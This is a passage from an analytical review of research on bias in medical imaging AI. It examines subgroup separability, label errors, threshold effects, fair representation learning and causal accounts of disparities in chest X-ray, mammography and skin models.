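Jones, Glocker and colleagues also built a model that predicted long stays in intensive care. Equalising its error rates between age groups in general units cut the accuracy gap there from 7 percentage points to 0.8, but the same correction increased the gap in cardiac units from about 7 points to 11.4. A developer who checked only the general units would have concluded that the correction had worked.

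In both applications, several things had changed at once, which is harder to correct than a single change. The tests also require data from both sites and a causal diagram drawn in advance. A similar test on groups A and B would show that doctors label mild signs differently in the two groups, but not which group's labels are right.

Metrics can still help to locate a problem. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the significant race gaps were in false-positive rate and not in AUC, which suggests that the problem lies in the shared threshold. The median gap in false-positive rate was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at one hospital and 6 at the other. The models may still rank patients better in some groups than in others, because at the first hospital the median AUC gap was 0.060 and a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant.

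Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. But it also detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients, so fewer false alarms did not mean better care. Race gaps in sensitivity were not statistically significant at either hospital. Fewer false alarms and fewer detections would both be expected if the models gave Hispanic patients lower scores overall. Gaps in false-alarm rate remained when the researchers balanced the pretraining data by race, and even when they used an image encoder with random weights, so pretraining is unlikely to be the main cause.

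Lotfinia and colleagues state that a significant gap does not show its cause or make a model unfair. As in the underdiagnosis dispute, a group's lower scores could reflect less disease, or disease that doctors failed to record. In the two-group example, AUC would be 1 in both groups whether or not the labels were right, so it cannot separate these explanations. The researchers suggest that developers examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing thresholds helps. If a group's low scores reflect a lower risk, lowering its threshold would send more of its healthy members for unnecessary tests. If doctors missed disease in the training data, the same change could find some of the patients they overlooked.

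## Has the account held up in experiments and in others' work?

The 2024 article contains no experiments. Later experiments support its main claim, that the type of bias affects which methods work, but they also contradict some of its advice. Most of them come from Glocker's group and its collaborators, so they are not independent checks.

### Subgroup separability

A model can treat subgroups differently only if it can tell them apart. Jones and Glocker use the term *subgroup separability* for how easily a patient's subgroup can be predicted from the image. They introduced the idea with Mélanie Roschewitz in 2023, and their 2025 primer restates it. For an image $x$, a label $y$ and subgroups $a$, the law of total probability gives

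$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x).$$

The factor $p(y \mid x, a)$ is the rule that links image to label within a subgroup, and $p(a \mid x)$ represents separability. The model applies only the subgroup's own rule if the image identifies the subgroup with certainty, but must apply the same average of the rules to everyone if the image contains no information about the subgroup.

Whether a model can recognise a patient's group matters when one group's labels are wrong. Suppose two groups are equally large, patients with a certain feature have a 60% risk of disease in both, and annotators have labelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. In that group, only 45% of patients with the feature have a positive label. A model that recognises the group predicts 45% for them and, with a cut-off of 50%, misses those who are sick. A model that can't recognise the group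 predicts 52.5% for everyone with the feature and still flags them.

The researchers measured separability by training classifiers to predict sex, age, race or skin type in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642, for sex in retinal photographs, to 0.986, for sex in MIMIC chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. For each combination, they trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all twenty on the original labels.

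They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in the five combinations with a separability below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall further as separability rose, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not. The exception was men in MIMIC, for whom accuracy also fell even though their labels were untouched. The researchers suspect that the model had learned separate rules for men and women, and so had fewer examples to learn each rule from.

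All six combinations above the 0.9 line are chest X-rays, and all five below it are skin or retinal images. Other differences between these datasets, such as their size or the difficulty of the diagnosis, could therefore explain part of the result.

### Wrong labels and the choice of threshold

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided that problem by using a single collection of about 192,000 mammograms. Their model classified breasts as low or high density. The subgroups were three makes of scanner, which a network could tell apart perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, they also split the images into three random groups, which the network could tell apart no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

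In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-highest of four density categories as low density. They then set the model's threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the low-density validation images, once using the original validation labels and once using altered ones. The table shows the true positive rate (the share of dense breasts that the model detected) in the group with altered labels, always scored against the original labels.

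| Group with altered labels | Share of images | No labels altered | Threshold set on original labels | Threshold set on altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| One random group | about 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

For the two small scanner groups, the harm came mainly from training. The model learned to give lower scores to dense breasts in the mislabelled group, while the threshold depended mostly on Hologic images. With the random groups, the model could not confine the error to one group, so it performed about equally well on all three.

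For Hologic, the poor detection came almost entirely from the threshold. Relabelling 30% of its 76,720 images in that category gives about 23,000 dense images a low-density label, and they make up roughly 19% of all the images with that label. If the threshold is set so that the model classes only 10% of "low-density" images as dense, the model has to miss about half of these mislabelled images, even if it makes no real false alarms. That is close to the 0.518 that Stanley and colleagues measured. A developer who saw this result might retrain the model, although its results with the clean threshold show that it still ranked the images well. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray results also pointed to the shared threshold.

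These results support the 2024 article's warning that annotation disparities make evaluation unreliable. But they cover only one rate and direction of error, and the groups were defined by scanner instead of demographics. Stanley and colleagues also had to assume that the original labels were right.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found a related problem without injecting any errors. It audited MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans whose automated tumour outlines have an age-related bias. Using those outlines for validation misrepresented how biased a model was, an effect the study calls a "Biased Ruler". Models that segment breast cancer do worse on younger patients. Researchers usually blame denser breast tissue, which would be a presentation disparity, but poorer labels, an annotation disparity, could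 also explain the gap. The study concludes that balancing the number of cases would not be enough to make such models fair.

### Can a model safely ignore the subgroup?

Fair representation learning tries to stop a model from encoding which subgroup an image belongs to. When separability is low, models encode little of this information anyway. In a later paper on the method, Jones and colleagues set out two conditions that it ought to meet. $R_{\text{ERM}}$ denotes what an ordinary model encodes about an image, and $R_{\text{FRL}}$ denotes what a model encodes after fair representation learning. The mutual information $I(U;V)$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

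The method has *effectiveness* if it removes subgroup information that ordinary training would have encoded:

$$I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{ERM}}) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{FRL}}) = 0.$$

It has *harmlessness* if the model keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label when the model is tested:

$$I_{\text{test}}(Y; R_{\text{FRL}}) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_Z, X_A).$$

Jones and colleagues prove that no method can have both in an IID test, where the training and test data come from the same distribution. The argument runs as follows:

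1. They assume that a well-trained ordinary model encodes only features that help to predict the label. If it encodes subgroup information, the training data must break the no-bias criterion. Effectiveness therefore requires biased training data.
2. A model that encodes nothing about the subgroup can use only $X_Z$, the signs of disease. The information in the whole image is $I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$, and such a model can capture at most the first term. Harmlessness therefore requires the second term to be zero, which means unbiased test data.
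3. In an IID test, the same distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased.

Step 1 has a gap. If a skin lesion is enough to determine the diagnosis, pigmentation adds nothing and the data meet the no-bias criterion. Yet if melanoma is more common in one group, a model that encodes only the lesion still reveals something about the patient's group. The conclusion still follows under the slightly stronger assumption that an ordinary model encodes nothing beyond the probability of disease. A harmless model must keep enough information to work out that probability, so it reveals at least as much about the patient's group as the ordinary model does.

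The proof explains why earlier benchmarks, which mostly split one dataset at random into training and test sets, found no consistent benefit from fair representation learning. It doesn't establish how large the loss in performance will be. It also measures that loss against the test labels, so a method that rightly ignores biased labelling will look worse in an IID test, where the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. Jones and colleagues add that hiding the subgroup might still help a model that has too little training data.

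They tested the theory in 660 training runs, covering the same eleven combinations, three training methods, four versions of the data (the original and three altered ones), and five random seeds. The methods were ERM, adversarial training, and a variant that removes subgroup information separately among patients with each label. On the original data, adversarial training matched ERM or did worse in both subgroups. It reduced performance most where separability was low, perhaps because the faint signs of the subgroup were entangled with the signs of disease.

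The researchers then trained models on data with an injected bias and tested them on the original data. Adversarial training beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) only when the bias was a presentation disparity and separability was high, and only in the group with the altered data. It brought little benefit when the bias was a prevalence or annotation disparity, and it reduced accuracy in both groups when separability was low. The variant showed the same trends.

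### The conflict with the paper's advice

In these experiments, removing subgroup information helped only in the setting with a presentation disparity. This is in tension with the 2024 article. Jones and colleagues had recommended the method for unfair prevalence disparities, citing promising results from adversarial training, but had doubted that any method worked in general for unfair presentation disparities.

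How the researchers injected the biases may explain some of this. They took a random half of the positive cases in one group and deleted them to create a prevalence disparity, slightly blurred their images to create a presentation disparity, or relabelled them as negative to create an annotation disparity.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick. Deleting 100 of the sick patients from the dataset lowers the prevalence from 20% to 11% (100 of 900). Blurring their images instead gives the same 11% among the sharp images. Since the test images are all sharp, an ordinary model that detects the blur can learn the same wrong prevalence from either dataset.

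The blurred patients, however, are still in the data. Because blur occurs in only one group, training a model to hide the group also pushes it to ignore blur. The model can then classify those 100 patients like other sick patients and recover the true rate of 20%. Hiding the group can't restore patients who were deleted from the data. If this explanation is right, the experiments show that the method can discard a superficial change to an image. The article's ultrasound example was harder because the tumours themselves differed.

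Colour helps to identify objects and blur does not, so the article may still be right that a hidden presentation disparity defeated adversarial training on CIFAR-S, the test set of colour and greyscale photographs. But if fair representation learning can succeed with one presentation disparity and fail with another, a developer choosing a method needs to know both the causal type of the disparity and how it changed the image.

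The results for annotation disparities are harder to explain. Adversarial training brought little benefit, even though the mislabelling experiment suggested that models are safer when they can't recognise the affected group. Hiding the group should help because, with two equally large groups, a model that relied on the average would learn from data in which 75% of sick patients are labelled as sick, instead of 50% in the affected group. Adversarial training may have removed too little subgroup information or made the diagnosis worse, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

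The recommendation for prevalence disparities has the least support. There is little theoretical reason to expect that hiding group membership would restore a missing disease rate, and the experiments found no gain. They did not test the article's other suggestions for that case, which were collecting more data and rebalancing. Jones and colleagues also caution that injected biases are unlikely to match the complexity of real ones.

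### Finding the cause of a gap

A performance gap between two subgroups can be caused by something other than the attribute that defines them. For example, a chest X-ray model performed better in one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the model was using them as signs of disease.

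Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation in four datasets. In their chest X-ray version, pacemakers and fluid around the lungs occurred together in the training data but not in the test data. The pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, so a model that relied on pacemakers was more accurate for one sex than the other. They tested four correction methods on each dataset, and applying the correction to the groups with the visible gap reduced overall performance in 10 of the 16 experiments.

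Correction worked better when it targeted the cause of the accuracy gap between groups. Accuracy in the worse-served group was 70.5% with ordinary training. Averaged over two methods that reweight the data, it was 69.4% when the correction used the groups themselves and 77.9% when it used the misleading feature together with the label.

This supports the argument that a metric alone is not enough to choose a remedy, although the experiment's design made rebalancing likely to fail. The groups with the gap were already the same size and had the label equally often, so rebalancing them could not weaken the misleading correlation. Alloula and colleagues also studied only this kind of misleading correlation, and left presentation and annotation disparities to future work.

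Software may help identify the mechanism. The method by Roschewitz and colleagues checks whether a change in prevalence accounts for a difference between two sets of images, and it needs no labels for the new images. They found that changes in prevalence were easiest to detect from a model's outputs, while changes in the images were easiest to detect with a separate network trained without labels. With 1,000 new images, the combined method correctly identified prevalence shifts 95% of the time on average, and mixtures of both changes 85% of the time.

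Those tests compared new data with reference data, not subgroups within a dataset. The method also can't detect a change in labelling, because such a change doesn't affect the images or the existing model's outputs. It would not show whether the doctors in the earlier two-group example had overlooked disease.

### Responses from outside the group

Bernhardt and colleagues and another team each wrote a letter about the 2021 underdiagnosis study, and *Nature Medicine* published a reply to both. There appears to have been no such exchange about the 2024 article.

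Some researchers cite the paper only in passing. In *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review from West China Hospital, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit it with a causal framework for understanding and reducing bias. They then list resampling, reweighting, adversarial training and synthetic data as remedies, but don't discuss which kind of bias each one suits.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University make more use of the causal approach in *CIPHER*. They cite the article as part of the basis for a system that generates synthetic training images, and they argue that a sensitive attribute can influence an image by four pathways. Elsewhere they wrongly cite the article as an example of "basic attribute resampling".

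| Name | Path in their diagram | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Population bias | Attribute → image | Bodily differences that are present regardless of disease |
| Manifestation bias | Attribute → disease → image | The same disease looking different between groups |
| Prevalence bias | Attribute → sampling → image | A group that is sampled less often, or has a different natural rate of disease |
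| Environment bias | Attribute → disease → sampling → image | Sampling that depends on both group and disease |

Jia and colleagues' names for the biases do not always match the causal arrows. They define manifestation bias as a difference that remains when the disease is held constant, but holding the disease constant blocks a path that runs through it. A difference in appearance requires a direct arrow from the attribute to the image. The arrow from the attribute to the disease means that the attribute affects who is ill, which the 2024 article calls a prevalence disparity. A difference in the natural rate of disease also belongs on that arrow, not on the path through sampling.

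The diagram also has no separate variable for the recorded label, so it leaves out annotation disparities. Jia and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say their system blocks every path by which the attribute can bias the data.

The system can be useful even if the diagram is wrong. It adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce scans in four ways. It can create a new image from a disease alone or from a disease and a patient group, and it can change either the group or the disease in a real image. The researchers added equal numbers of synthetic images to the real ones and trained a diagnostic model on the mixture.

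Jia and colleagues measured fairness as the largest difference in AUC between any two subgroups, and compared their full system with one that generated images from the disease alone. The gap was 8.5% to 61.6% smaller with the full system, and 35.8% smaller on average over seven comparisons. They describe that range as a result under distribution shift, but its lowest and highest values both come from skin images, for which they report no test under distribution shift. When they trained on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested on MIMIC, the age gap shrank by 35.8% and the race gap by 43.7%. Average AUC rose by only 0.001 in that test, and by 0.027 on the skin images.

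A smaller gap could come from better results in the worst-served group or poorer results in the best-served one, so the 2024 article's warning that performance gaps mean little on their own still applies. The small rise in average AUC rules out a general decline but not a decline in one group. With seven age groups, some of the difference between the best and the worst will also be due to chance. AUC measures only ranking, so it would miss the kind of threshold error that halved detection in the Hologic mammograms.

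The synthetic images carry a risk of their own, because Jia and colleagues' generator learned what disease looks like in each group from the existing data. If patients in one group were scanned at a later stage of disease, the synthetic images for that group may also show later-stage disease.
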